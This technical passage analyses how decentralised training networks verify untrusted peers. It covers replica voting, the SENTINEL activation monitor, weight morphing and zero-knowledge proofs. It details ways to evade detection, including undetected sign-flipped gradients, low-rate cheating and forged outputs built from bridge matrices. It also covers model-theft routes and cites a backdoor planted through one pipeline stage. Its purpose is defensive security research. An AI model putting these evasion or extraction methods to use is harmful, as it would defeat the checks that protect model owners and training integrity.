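- A 10% coalition facing 17 replicas has a 13% chance of a majority at some point, and a 65% chance of holding all 32 stages on at least one day.

If the network drew places just once, the 10% coalition would have only a 0.3% chance of holding all 32 stages. Slow reassignment therefore helps a great deal against both kinds of attack. But a network whose volunteers come and go can't keep its places fixed, and a large coalition is still likely to get the model eventually.

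Model theft is also the worse failure, because nobody can take back a stolen model. A dishonest majority can damage training until somebody notices, but the network can then go back to an earlier checkpoint. This looks like a good reason to keep the number of replicas low.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the extraction column also assumes that peers don't save old copies of their stage. For peers who do, the weaker formula for partial incompatibility applies. If the network redraws places at every step, a 1% coalition facing five replicas has an even chance of getting all 32 stages after about 190 steps, or an hour and a half. With three replicas, it takes about 510 steps, or a little over four hours (this reference's calculation). Real reassignment is much slower, which would lengthen both times. But using fewer replicas only delays the theft, and it makes the votes much less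 safe. With three replicas, the same coalition has a majority in some stage in nearly 1% of assignments. A network that can't stop peers from saving copies should probably choose the number of replicas that honest checking needs and protect against theft in another way.

### Needing one honest replica instead of most of them

Refereed delegation needs fewer replicas than majority voting because one honest party is enough to win a dispute. The network therefore needs at least one honest replica at every stage. The chance that some stage has none is about $S\,p^R$. For 32 stages, a 10% coalition and five replicas per stage, this is $32 \times 0.1^5$, or about 3 in 10,000. Majority voting needs 17 replicas per stage to reach about the same safety.

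Replacing the vote with a referee roughly doubles the coalition that the network can withstand, from about 3% to about 6% (this reference's calculation, with the same free redrawing as in the table). Against a 6% coalition, four replicas leave about a 4 in 10,000 chance that some stage has no honest replica, and a 0.1% chance of extraction in a million steps. At 7%, four replicas are too few to meet the first of these targets, and five are too many to meet the extraction target. Under the formula, five replicas are still too many to stop a 10% coalition from extracting the model.

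An honest replica in the stage helps only if it runs the disputed batch. If the network picks one random checker per sampled batch, a coalition that controls 10% of the possible checkers will have an accomplice doing the check about a tenth of the time. Picking the checker after 2A has committed to its output prevents 2A from cheating only when an accomplice will check it, and repeated checks make it unlikely that 2A will keep drawing accomplices.

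The calculation also treats replicas as independent. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude, or fail together because they rent machines in the same datacenter. Someone who broke into that datacenter would control all of those machines, so the number of separate owners would overstate the network's safety.

### What the honest-majority lemma guarantees

SENTINEL, the statistical check from Dolatabadi and colleagues, also needs fewer than half of the replicas in each stage to be malicious. They prove a lemma about when random assignment delivers this. In this reference's notation, let $b$ be the number of malicious machines among all $RS$, and $\epsilon$ the chance of failure that the network will accept. If

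$$b \le \frac{RS}{2} - S\sqrt{\frac{R}{2}\ln\frac{S}{\epsilon}},$$

then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, every stage has strictly fewer than $R/2$ malicious machines.

The proof takes two steps. Treat each machine as malicious with probability $b/(RS)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average, says that a given stage loses its honest majority with probability at most

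$$\exp\!\left(-2R\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{b}{RS}\right)^2\right).$$

Multiplying by $S$ covers the case in which any stage fails. Setting the result equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $b$ gives the lemma.

This condition is sufficient, but very loose for small numbers of replicas. Its right-hand side is positive only when $R$ exceeds $2\ln(S/\epsilon)$. For 32 stages, the lemma therefore gives no guarantee below 17 replicas if the allowed chance of failure is 1%, or below 24 if it is 3 in 10,000, even when only one machine in the whole network is malicious.

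The exact binomial calculation is much more favourable. At 17 replicas and a 1% chance of failure, the lemma allows six malicious machines out of 544, while the exact calculation allows about 80, or 15%. To withstand a 10% coalition at the same level of risk, the lemma requires 26 replicas and the exact calculation 11. (All these figures are this reference's own.) A network sized using the lemma would have more than twice as many holders as it needed, and each extra holder would give a thief another place to steal the weights from. The lemma is more useful for showing that, with enough replicas, a network can tolerate a malicious share approaching one half.

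The experiments with SENTINEL don't test this condition, because the researchers set the number of malicious machines in every stage. In the main experiments, they assumed that the first stage and the last two of the 16 were honest, and made two of the eight replicas malicious in each of the other 13. By this reference's calculation, if the replicas in those 13 stages had been drawn at random from a pool that was 25% malicious, at least one stage would have had four or more malicious replicas about 79% of the time. The results therefore show how the method performs when every stage has an honest majority, which a real network with eight replicas per stage and that many attackers would usually lack.

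### Checking a stage whose basis keeps changing

Morphing puts extra conditions on recomputation. The first is that the checker must be in the same basis as the machine it checks. Replicas already meet this condition, so with five replicas per stage, ten machines know each transform whether or not the replicas check one another.

An outside verifier has a harder time because it must first download the stage's weights. One of 13 equal stages of the Pluralis model takes up about 2.6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, which a 100-megabit connection downloads in three and a half minutes. With a morphing step every 30 seconds, the copy would be seven steps old on arrival. The verifier therefore also needs the transforms from both boundaries, during the download and for as long as it keeps checking. It then has everything a replica has, so the extraction formula should count it as a replica.

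A verifier that moves between stages should also wait the same two steps as a newcomer, for the same reason. A party with two such verifiers could get around the wait, as a thief with two machines could. IOTA-style checking, in which one validator visits many stages, therefore works poorly with morphing.

**Rounding.** Each replica multiplies its weights by the transform on its own hardware, and two machines may round the products differently. In Long and colleagues' design, the high-precision copy keeps these differences tiny for a finished model, so a check with a tolerance can allow for them. A hash comparison fails if even one bit differs. Exact recomputation would therefore need the morphing step itself to run on software that fixes the order of every sum. This is this report's inference, and nobody seems to have combined morphing with such software.

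The easiest time to check a batch is before the next morphing step. A replica can check one step late if it keeps the latest transforms until the next ones arrive. It converts the old input to the current basis, runs the stage, converts the output back, and compares. To go two steps back, it needs the product of two transforms at each boundary. This product is a bridge matrix, which the replica should be unable to compute because it has deleted the earlier transform. With steps 30 seconds apart, a replica that follows the rules can therefore check work from the last minute at most.

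Training allows more time, since one of the experiments by Long and colleagues applied a transform only every 100 training steps. But a replay that covers several morphing steps has to include the transforms. A verifier that repeats 400 training steps therefore obtains roughly four transforms and can multiply them together. This is new information for an outsider, but not for a replica that was in the stage at the time.

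### Disputes that arrive late

Refereed delegation requires that both sides can return to an earlier state. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model take a few hundred gigabytes of storage, and 100 checkpoints a few terabytes, counting only the weights. In a pipeline, each machine would store only its own stage. For one of 13 stages of the Pluralis model, 20 checkpoints take about 53 gigabytes, which is manageable on a home computer.

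With morphing, the hashes that 2A recorded also belong to an old basis, so today's weights can't reproduce them. To defend its output, 2A needs one of two things, and this reference has worked out what each would take at that model's size with a step every 30 seconds:

- A snapshot of the stage at every morphing step, which comes to about 7.6 terabytes a day.
- A log of the transforms at both boundaries, about 0.6 terabytes a day. This is enough to rerun the stage within a tolerance, but not to compare single operations by their hashes, because those depend on the exact old weights inside the stage.

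Either one gives its holder the bridge matrices for the entire period. Long and colleagues want every machine to discard its transforms immediately, but a long dispute period requires machines to keep them.

A dishonest peer can save all this anyway, but the rule changes what honest peers have on their disks. If they delete their transforms and old weights, a thief who approaches them a month later can get only what they still hold. If they keep records, the thief can buy or hack a month of history. Snapshots of all 32 stages from the same step also fit together without any bridge matrix, so the thief can take as long as the network keeps its records to reach every stage, rather than three steps, or 90 seconds.

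Giving newcomers old records so that they can help with old disputes would be worse still. Suppose the network keeps a week of history. A thief with one machine joins stage 7, downloads the week's snapshots, leaves, and rejoins under another name in stage 8 before the week is over. The two sets of snapshots overlap in time, so the thief has both stages from the same moment without ever having been in both at once. If getting into another useful stage takes longer than a week, the thief can still stay in the current stage and save new snapshots until a second machine joins a neighboring stage.

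This exposure comes from the machines that must be ready to supply the disputed numbers, not from the referee. A network that uses both refereeing and morphing should therefore leave each record with the machine that made it, refuse to pass old records to newcomers, and have the software delete them after a short challenge period. The drawback is that a false output goes unpunished if nobody challenges it in time. This may be acceptable in training, because the next stage uses the numbers within seconds and a late verdict can't undo the damage. But a customer who finds out a week later that a finished model's answer was false would have no case to bring, because both sides would have deleted the weights that could settle it.

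## Statistical checks that never see the weights

Recomputation requires someone to hold the stage's weights, and settling a late dispute requires someone to have kept old ones. A verifier that works without weights avoids both problems. SENTINEL, which Pluralis Research published in March 2026, takes this approach. Trusted machines relay every message between stages. They can tell whether 2A's output resembles what stage 2 usually sends, but not whether it is the right answer for its input.

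### Running averages and alarms

For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average $m$ of the activations and updates it at every training step:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{X}_t,$$

where $\bar{X}_t$ is the mean of the messages from the stage's replicas at step $t$. Dolatabadi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so a message loses half its weight in the average after six or seven steps. A second average, with $\beta = 0.8$, follows the activation gradients. Each average is the same size as a message, and an ordinary processor can keep it up to date.

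The verifier measures the distance between each new message and the average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference between corresponding numbers.
- The Euclidean distance, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread.
- The share of numbers whose signs disagree.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of numbers onto random directions and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other.

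One abnormal distance is enough for an alarm. To decide what is abnormal, the verifier looks at the distances of unsuspicious messages over the last 100 steps. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are their lower quartile, median and upper quartile, it flags a message at distance $\Gamma$ when

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

The factor $k$ usually starts at 1.5 and adjusts itself to keep the rate of false alarms near a chosen target.

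Suppose each message from stage 2 contains only two numbers, and the stored average is $(2, -1)$. Recent mean absolute differences had a median of 0.15 and quartiles of 0.10 and 0.20, so with $k = 1.5$ the alarm goes off at 0.30. 2B sends $(2.2, -0.9)$ and 2C sends $(1.9, -1.2)$. Each differs from the average by 0.15, so both pass. 2A has flipped the signs of its output and sends $(-2.1, 1.0)$, which differs by 3.05. The verifier flags 2A and uses the other two messages to update the average to $(2.005, -1.005)$. The verifier would also flag a machine that skipped the computation and returned the stored average, because a difference of zero is too small.

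If machine 2A in stage 2 sends garbage, machine 3C in stage 3 will produce abnormal-looking output even if it computes correctly. The verifier after stage 2 warns the later verifiers, which then don't penalize 3C for that batch or include the batch in their averages. The batch continues to the end of the pipeline. On the way back, the verifiers replace its gradients with the stored averages, so that the other machines can still train and 2A gets no sign that it has been detected.

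A machine's fifth violation brings a permanent ban, and a deviation more than 100 times the limit brings an immediate ban. Because 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation, a machine could send one false message in every hundred steps forever, though it would save only about 1% of its computation. If more than half of a stage's replicas look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a shift in the training and passes them all.

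### What SENTINEL caught and what it missed

The main experiment simulated 128 machines, in 16 stages of eight replicas, training a model of 0.6 billion weights for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the machines in each attacked stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. The table gives results for one of three sets of training text. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accused machines that were malicious) with recall (the share of malicious machines the verifiers caught). Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

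| What the malicious machines sent | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: random values | 100% | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Activations: every sign flipped | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: true values plus noise | 88% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
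| Gradients: random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients: noise shaped like honest output | 86–88% | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Gradients: every sign flipped | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Gradients: 10% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Gradients: 30% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.94 | 3.93 |

A few machines sending zeros can wipe out everything a model has learned, leaving it with a loss of 11.76, the same as if it considered every token in Llama 3's vocabulary equally likely. SENTINEL stops this attack, usually within seven steps. It also catches the two attacks that Lu and colleagues simulated in 2023, sign-flipped activations and random gradients.

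Sign-flipped gradients went completely undetected. They raised the loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, and so raised perplexity from about 46 to between 49 and 54. This increase is not small, although Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. Without an attack, the same model's loss fell from 3.82 after 5,000 steps to 3.35 after 30,000. At that rate, this reference roughly estimates that closing the largest gap, 0.17, would take nearly a doubling of the training, though probably somewhat less because loss falls faster early on.

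The likely reason for the failure, also this reference's inference, is that gradients from different batches point in different directions and average out to almost nothing, so a gradient and its negative are about equally far from the average. Activations have an average well away from zero, so a flipped sign stands out.

The same failures occurred on a second set of training text. On a third, the verifiers did accuse some machines when attackers flipped 1% of the gradient signs, but only 12% of the accused machines were guilty. When attackers flipped the signs of 10% of their activations on the second text, about half of the machines that SENTINEL accused were honest.

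Against a mixture of attacks, with 37.5% of the machines malicious, the four measures together scored 88% and kept the loss at 3.83. The best single measure, the mean absolute difference, scored 79%. With any of the other three alone, the attackers wrecked the training.

Detection was weaker in larger runs. With 256 machines, the verifiers caught only about a quarter of those that added noise to their activations. In a model of 1.2 billion weights they caught none, and when machines sent old activations, five out of every eight accusations were wrong. The largest test trained a model of 4 billion weights on 176 simulated machines against a mixture of false activations. Precision was 95% but recall was only 69%, for an F1 score of about 80%. Although the verifiers missed nearly a third of the malicious machines, the final loss was only slightly higher than without an attack, at 3.71 compared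 with 3.67.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL on 128 separate cloud machines connected through SWARM. The verifiers flagged no honest machines and caught two thirds of the machines that attacked activations and gradients. However, SWARM sends each batch to whichever machine is free, so one undetected attacker can gradually corrupt every verifier's average. The verifiers might then flag all the honest machines in the stage.

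An attacker who knew the method and tracked the average did no better, and the verifiers caught every such machine. But that attack was crude, raising the loss to 7.78 when nobody was checking, so the result is little evidence that the verifiers would catch a patient attacker who stays just inside the limits.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected errors must be small, that these errors can change the weights' gradients only by a limited amount, and that training therefore still settles close to a point where the loss has levelled off.

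Let $\tau$ be the alarm threshold, $\gamma$ the malicious share of a stage (below one half), and $L_\Omega$ the fastest rate at which the distance measure can change as a message changes. According to the theorem, an error can escape the alarm only if its size $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\tau}{L_\Omega (1+\gamma)}.$$

An error of that size shifts the stage's gradients by at most $\zeta = \gamma\, G\, \varepsilon$, where $G$ measures how much the later stages can amplify it. Let $A_N$ be the average squared size of the gradient over the first $N$ steps. Then

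$$A_N \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{start}}-\ell_{\min}}{N} + C_2\,\zeta^2 + D\,\sigma^2\right).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{start}}$ is the starting loss, $\ell_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary noise from training on random batches. The constants $\alpha$, $C_2$ and $D$ depend on the optimizer and the shape of the loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the attackers' term, $C_2\zeta^2/\alpha$, does not.

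On this reference's reading, the proof of the first inequality has a gap. It shows that an error below that size doesn't set off the alarm, but the theorem depends on the converse, that every larger error does set it off, which is false. Suppose a stage's average gradient is zero. A machine that flips every sign changes its message by twice the message's length, but the mean absolute difference from the average stays the same. The experiments with flipped gradients look like a practical case of this. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the harm is small if the errors are small, but the alarm doesn't guarantee small errors.

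The bound can also be loose. If each of ten later stages can at most double an error, $G$ includes a factor of 1,024. The theorem covers gradient descent with momentum and a fixed threshold, but the experiments used AdamW with adaptive thresholds.

Even a tight bound would describe only the progress of training, not what the model does on particular inputs. A model can reach a normal loss and still misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controls one middle stage can plant such behaviour with almost no effect on validation loss. They didn't test the attack against SENTINEL, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave hidden behaviour outside the scope of their method.

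### Whom the network still has to trust

SENTINEL needs a majority of honest replicas in every stage, which random assignment doesn't always provide. It also relies on several parties being honest without any check:

- **The verifiers.** They relay all the messages, so they could alter any of them or ban anyone. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's organiser to run them, at about $0.15 an hour each on rented processors, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage.
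- **The first stage and the last two.** An attacker in the first stage could tamper with the text, and one at the end could tamper with the loss. In a model of 16 equal stages, trusted machines would therefore have to run almost a fifth of it.
- **Everyone during the warm-up.** The averages need a clean start, so only honest machines take part in the first 1,000 steps. If the organiser supplies them all, the organiser has a complete early version of the model.
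- **The replicas when they average their gradients.** SENTINEL checks the messages between stages but not the exchange within a stage. In a test with two established defences for that exchange, F1 scores stayed at 83–87%.

A verifier may threaten non-extractability even if it holds no weights. It receives the inputs and outputs of every stage it monitors, and a thief could train a replacement stage on those pairs. In the SWARM version, each of the 32 verifiers follows its batches through the entire pipeline. By this reference's reasoning, someone who broke into one of them could try to replace all the stages this way without joining the network as a peer. Agora's newer routing, in which machines send their output directly to one another, leaves no place for this kind of verifier.

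### What a morphing step does to the average

Neither Dolatabadi and colleagues nor Long and colleagues discuss using SENTINEL and morphing together, so the rest of this section is this report's own analysis.

Suppose honest activations at a boundary average $\mu$. After a morphing step applies the orthogonal transform $T$, they average $\mu T$, but the verifier still compares them with $\mu$. Applying $T(1)$ from the earlier toy example to the two-number network moves the honest average from $(2,-1)$ to $(1,2)$. The mean absolute difference is 2, far above the limit of 0.30, so the verifier flags every honest machine in the stage.

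At a real boundary with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation leaves $\mu T$ nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and about $\sqrt{2}\,\|\mu\|$ away from it. Long and colleagues measured the same factor of $\sqrt{2}$ when they applied random rotations to weight matrices. SENTINEL always catches sign-flipped activations, which are $2\|\mu\|$ away on average, so it would very probably flag honest activations after a morphing step. The gradient check should be less affected, because if the average gradient is close to zero, rotating it changes little.

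SENTINEL's rule for natural shifts partly covers this case. More than half of the stage looks abnormal, so the verifier accepts everyone and lets the average adapt. After $k$ more steps, the remaining error is

$$m_{t+k} - \mu T = \beta^k(\mu - \mu T).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the error takes 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial size and 44 to fall to a hundredth. Until the error is small, the check is effectively off, and the timing is visible to every machine in the stage because each has just applied $T$ to its own weights. If the network morphs every 100 training steps, attackers are safe at least a fifth of the time. Long and colleagues morphed their networks every half million tokens, which is about five steps at the batch size of the main SENTINEL experiment, and at that rate the average would never catch up.

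The published pseudocode would do worse, because it adds violations and bans replicas before testing whether most of the stage looks abnormal, and it doesn't reverse either afterwards. Following it literally would probably ban every replica of a stage within five steps of a morphing step. According to the accompanying text, training should continue normally in such cases, so this looks like an oversight, but anyone who combined the two methods would have to fix it.

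### Repairing the average

The most direct repair is to give the verifier each transform. Averaging and multiplying by a matrix can happen in either order, since

$$\beta\, m T + (1-\beta)\,\bar{X} T = \left[\beta\, m + (1-\beta)\,\bar{X}\right]T.$$

The verifier can therefore replace $m$ with $mT$ without losing anything. If $T$ is orthogonal, the gradient average changes in the same way. The mean absolute difference and the count of disagreeing signs depend on the basis, but their typical values should be similar across random bases, so the old thresholds should still be roughly right.

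However, the verifier can multiply the transforms together to get the bridge matrix between any two dates. In the SWARM version, every verifier would have the transforms for every boundary, so a thief who broke into one verifier would then need only one copy of each stage, from any date. In the earlier network of 20 stages, that would take about 72 arrivals, the same as without morphing.

A variation would reveal much less to the verifier. Just before the replicas delete $T$, the verifier could send them its average, $m$, ask for $mT$ back, and accept the answer that most of them give. It would then learn only one pair of a vector and its transform, and working out a rotation in 2,048 dimensions takes about 2,048 such pairs. The verifier would have to store a single average for all tokens, because a separate average for each position in the text would reveal a pair for each position. The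 replicas would learn the average, but the attackers who tracked it in the experiment gained nothing. Nobody has tested this variation, and it wouldn't stop a dishonest verifier from recording the activations themselves and trying to align them.

Restarting the average after each morphing step requires no secrets, but it leaves the verifier with only the current messages for comparison. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared machines with the average of a single step while attackers sent old activations, the verifiers caught every attacker, but 77% of the machines they accused were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25. A little history may be enough, since the F1 score was 97% with $\beta = 0.6$, where a message loses half its weight in under two steps. The check might therefore recover within about five steps of a restart. That would be acceptable with a morphing step every 100 training steps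 but useless with one every five. An attacker could also slightly shift the range of values that looks honest after each restart, and the verifier would have no older average to show the drift.

The verifier could instead rely on quantities that an orthogonal transform doesn't change. If each row $x_i$ of $X$ represents one token, then

$$\|x_i T\|^2 = x_i\, T T^{\top} x_i^{\top} = \|x_i\|^2, \qquad (XT)(XT)^{\top} = X\,T T^{\top} X^{\top} = XX^{\top}.$$

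The verifier can keep statistics on the squared length of each token's activations and on $XX^{\top}$, which contains the inner products between every pair of tokens. It can keep these indefinitely without learning any of the transforms. If the transforms stretched the activations slightly, these values would drift a little and the verifier's limits on them would have to be wider.

These quantities also stay the same under any rotation an attacker applies. Flipping every sign is one such rotation, because $(-X)(-X)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The verifier would therefore miss this attack, which SENTINEL catches every time and which raised the loss to 4.11 when unchecked. Checking lengths alone would also miss random sign flips, but the products between different tokens would change, because flipping a share $s$ of the signs multiplies them by $(1-2s)^2$ on average. Flipping 30% of the signs shrinks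 the products to 16% of their true size, which is easy to detect. Flipping 1% shrinks them only to 96%, which is probably within the normal variation of honest text, yet it did more damage than flipping 30%, with a final loss of 4.67 compared with 4.57.

Comparing replicas would recover some of what is lost. If $a$ and $b$ are the average activations from 2A and 2B, then $(aT)(bT)^{\top} = ab^{\top}$, so this product doesn't depend on the basis either. It turns negative when one of the two replicas flips its signs, and comparing both with a third shows which one did. The verifier could also compare $XX^{\top}$ before and after a stage. Each layer only adds a correction to its input, so tokens that are similar before the stage should usually still be fairly similar after it. Old or random activations would break that pattern. Nobody appears to have tried either test.

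Requesting $mT$ from the replicas preserves more of SENTINEL than the other repairs do, and it reveals little. All of the repairs would need new calibration, because SENTINEL's experiments used AdamW and morphing requires an optimizer such as Muon.

### Forgeries made of honest activations

Morphing itself depends on a statistical check. Long and colleagues rely partly on comparing a stage's output with its earlier output to catch a thief who sends the same forged activations on two dates, but they don't explain how to compare outputs across a change of basis. The comparison could use the lengths and products that stay unchanged, or an average that the replicas keep up to date.

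A thief can forge an output that passes statistical checks. Suppose the thief holds stage 5 of a finished model on two dates and recorded the stage's correct output $X$ for some text on the first. The two copies of stage 5 give the thief the bridge matrix $\hat{T}$ for the boundary after it. On the second date, the thief sends $X\hat{T}$ instead of the correct output. These are exactly the activations that stage 5 would produce for the old text in the current basis, so their average, lengths and products are all normal. They are wrong only because the stage received a different text. A verifier that looks only at outputs can't detect this, however good its statistics are. Comparing $XX^{\top}$ before and after the stage might reveal the forgery, and rerunning the batch on a replica certainly would.

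## Proofs that hide the weights, and trusted hardware

Rerunning the batch would catch such a forgery, but whoever reruns it needs the stage's weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the machine that did the work can instead convince others that its result is right without revealing the weights. Other designs rely on a machine the network trusts, which masks the data it sends out and checks what comes back, or on a trusted chip that runs the stage in memory its owner can't read.

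### Freivalds' check

Nearly all of a stage's arithmetic goes into matrix products. Suppose 2A multiplies its activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ and reports the result as $Y$. In 1977 Freivalds published a way to check such a claim without redoing the multiplication. The verifier draws a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether

$$X(Wr) = Yr.$$

In a small example, let

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad XW=\begin{pmatrix}4&7\\7&6\end{pmatrix},$$

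and suppose 2A reports a 9 in place of the 6. With $r=(5,2)$, the verifier gets $Wr=(12,11)$ and $X(Wr)=(34,47)$. But $Yr=(34,53)$, so the check fails. It would have passed if the second number in $r$ had happened to be zero.

Real systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so a wrong result very rarely passes the check by chance. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of missing a wrong result as $1/p$ for one random vector and $1/p^k$ for $k$ of them. For a 31-bit prime, $1/p$ is about one in two billion. With a text of 4,096 tokens and a square matrix 5,120 numbers wide, the check takes about 68 million multiplications, while the product itself takes 107 billion (this reference's calculation).

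The verifier doesn't need $W$, because someone who holds the weights can compute $s=Wr$ in advance and hand over only $r$ and $s$, which is 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. The verifier then has to trust whoever computed $s$. 2A must never learn $r$, because anyone who knows it can construct a wrong $Y$ that passes. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an older system, Slalom, reuses such a secret and leaks information over repeated queries.

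A bigger problem is that a verifier that sees both $X$ and $Y$ for a product inside the stage can work out the weights. Each token gives it another set of linear equations in the entries of $W$, so after 5,120 sufficiently varied tokens, or two texts, it can solve for the whole matrix. A verifier that isn't supposed to learn the weights therefore must not see the intermediate results.

### Proving one matrix product

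In a zero-knowledge proof, 2A keeps $W$ and the intermediate results private but publishes commitments to them. A commitment is a short value that fixes a matrix without disclosing it. 2A can later prove the value of a chosen weighted sum of the entries, and it can't alter the entries to suit the question. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how current systems combine commitments with a protocol called sumcheck. For one product, the procedure is roughly this:

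1. 2A publishes a commitment to $W$ before the batch arrives, and commitments to $X$ and $Y$ afterwards.
2. The verifier sends random numbers, which determine a weight for every row of $Y$ (the vector $a$) and for every column (the vector $b$). These shrink the whole of $Y$ to a single number,
$$a^{\top} Y b = \sum_k (a^{\top}X)_k\,(Wb)_k .$$
This is Freivalds' idea applied from both sides.
3. Sumcheck reduces the 5,120 products on the right to one product, in 13 short rounds.
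4. 2A opens the commitments at the points that the random numbers have picked out, and the verifier checks that the values fit together.

A sum of just two products shows how a round works. Suppose 2A claims that $2\times4+3\times5=23$. The line $2+t$ gives 2 and 3 at $t=0$ and $t=1$, and the line $4+t$ gives 4 and 5. 2A sends the polynomial

$$g(t)=(2+t)(4+t)=t^2+6t+8,$$

and the verifier confirms that $g(0)+g(1)=23$. The verifier then picks a random $t$, say 10, where $g(10)=168$. 2A has to prove that the two lines reach 12 and 14 there, and $12\times14$ is indeed 168. To claim a total of 24, 2A would have to send a different polynomial, which could agree with the true one at no more than two values of $t$. In a longer sum, each round halves the number of terms.

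The 14 in this example is $-9\times4+10\times5$, a weighted sum of two entries of $W$, so each opening reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system masks these values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a fast system without masks and estimates that about 19,000 of the system's proofs would completely reveal a private model.

For functions other than sums and products, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, the system fixes a lookup table of all valid input-output pairs, and 2A proves that every pair it used is in the table. 2A can derive the "random" numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be online and anyone can check the finished proof later.

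*NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to join such proofs that would suit a pipeline. The method hashes the activations at every layer boundary and proves each layer separately against the hashes on either side. In a network, 2A could prove stage 2 against the hash of what 1B sent and the hash of what 3C received (this reference's inference). The verifier would need only the hashes, the commitment to the weights and the proof. This would catch the thief who sends honest activations from an old text, because those activations don't follow from the new input.

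A proof can also help with late disputes. A customer who keeps the proof for an answer can use it a week later, even if every machine has since deleted the weights.

However, a valid proof ties the output only to the weights that 2A committed to. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can advertise a large model but choose weights that make many layers pass their input through unchanged. Every proof is valid, though the provider does only the work of a much smaller model. 2A could likewise commit to made-up weights for stage 2 and produce valid proofs for all its results. For a finished model, the network can prevent this by publishing one official commitment for each stage. During training, the weights change with every update, so 2A would also have to prove that each new commitment follows from the last.

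### From one commitment to the next

For the simplest update, $W' = W-\eta G$, 2A has to prove that $G$ is the correct gradient and that the new commitment contains $W'$. If $h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$, then $G = X^{\top}h$, which is also a matrix product, so the same protocol covers it. The subtraction may add almost no work, because some commitments are sums of elliptic curve points with the matrix entries as coefficients, and anyone can combine such commitments to $W$ and $G$ into a commitment to $W'$.

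Updates from real optimizers are harder to prove. For a Muon update, 2A would have to show that it factored the running average $M$ correctly as $ASB^{\top}$. It could do this without proving how it found the factors, by committing to all three and proving that their product is $M$, that $A$ and $B$ have perpendicular unit columns, and that $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The proof would need some tolerance for rounding. If replicas also average their weights, the proof has to refer to the other replicas' commitments too. This scheme is this reference's own suggestion.

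A morphing step would need proofs from the machines on both sides of the boundary. The step replaces $V$ with $V'=VT$ in stage 1 and $U$ with $U'=T^{-1}U$ in stage 2. Using the same commitment to $T$, the stage 1 machine proves that $V'=VT$ and the stage 2 machine proves that $TU'=U$. If the network requires orthogonal transforms, either machine also proves that $TT^{\top}$ is the identity. The verifier never sees $T$, so it can't compute a bridge matrix. Nobody appears to have built such a proof.

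The commitments themselves take time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights with elliptic curves on an Nvidia A100, a datacenter GPU. One of the 13 stages of the Pluralis model has about 0.66 billion weights and would take 82 to 94 seconds, so 2A couldn't recommit to the whole stage between morphing steps 30 seconds apart. Hash-based commitments are much faster. Solberg's prover handles about 600 billion committed numbers in 398 seconds, proof included, which suggests about a second for the stage. But nobody can add hash-based commitments together, so the subtraction in an update would need its own proof. (The estimates for the stage are this reference's own.)

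Some systems already link training steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for proving that a model's final weights were produced from a public starting point by permitted updates on committed data. The method merges the proofs of individual steps into one. It was designed for fine-tuning, which usually adjusts only a small set of added weights.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to check full training without proving every step. The trainer would hash selected intermediate results at every step and link the hashes in a chain. An auditor would later pick a few steps at random. The trainer would rerun each of them and prove that randomly chosen numbers from the rerun match both the hashes and the agreed calculation. They estimate that this would slow training by about 2–10%,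 not counting the work of producing the proofs. The system doesn't exist yet, and they expect a first version to take about three years.

Their trainer runs a datacenter, where an independent device on the network cables records what the machines really sent. In a pipeline of strangers, the next machine could do that job by confirming the hash of what it received. The trainer also has to keep old weights for the steps an auditor might pick, which would help a thief in a network with morphing. (Both comparisons are this reference's own.)

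### What the proofs cost

Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024, when the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced a given response. Solberg's Sable appeared the same month. For training, the most relevant measurements come from *VeriLoRA* (2025), which proves the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of one fine-tuning step.

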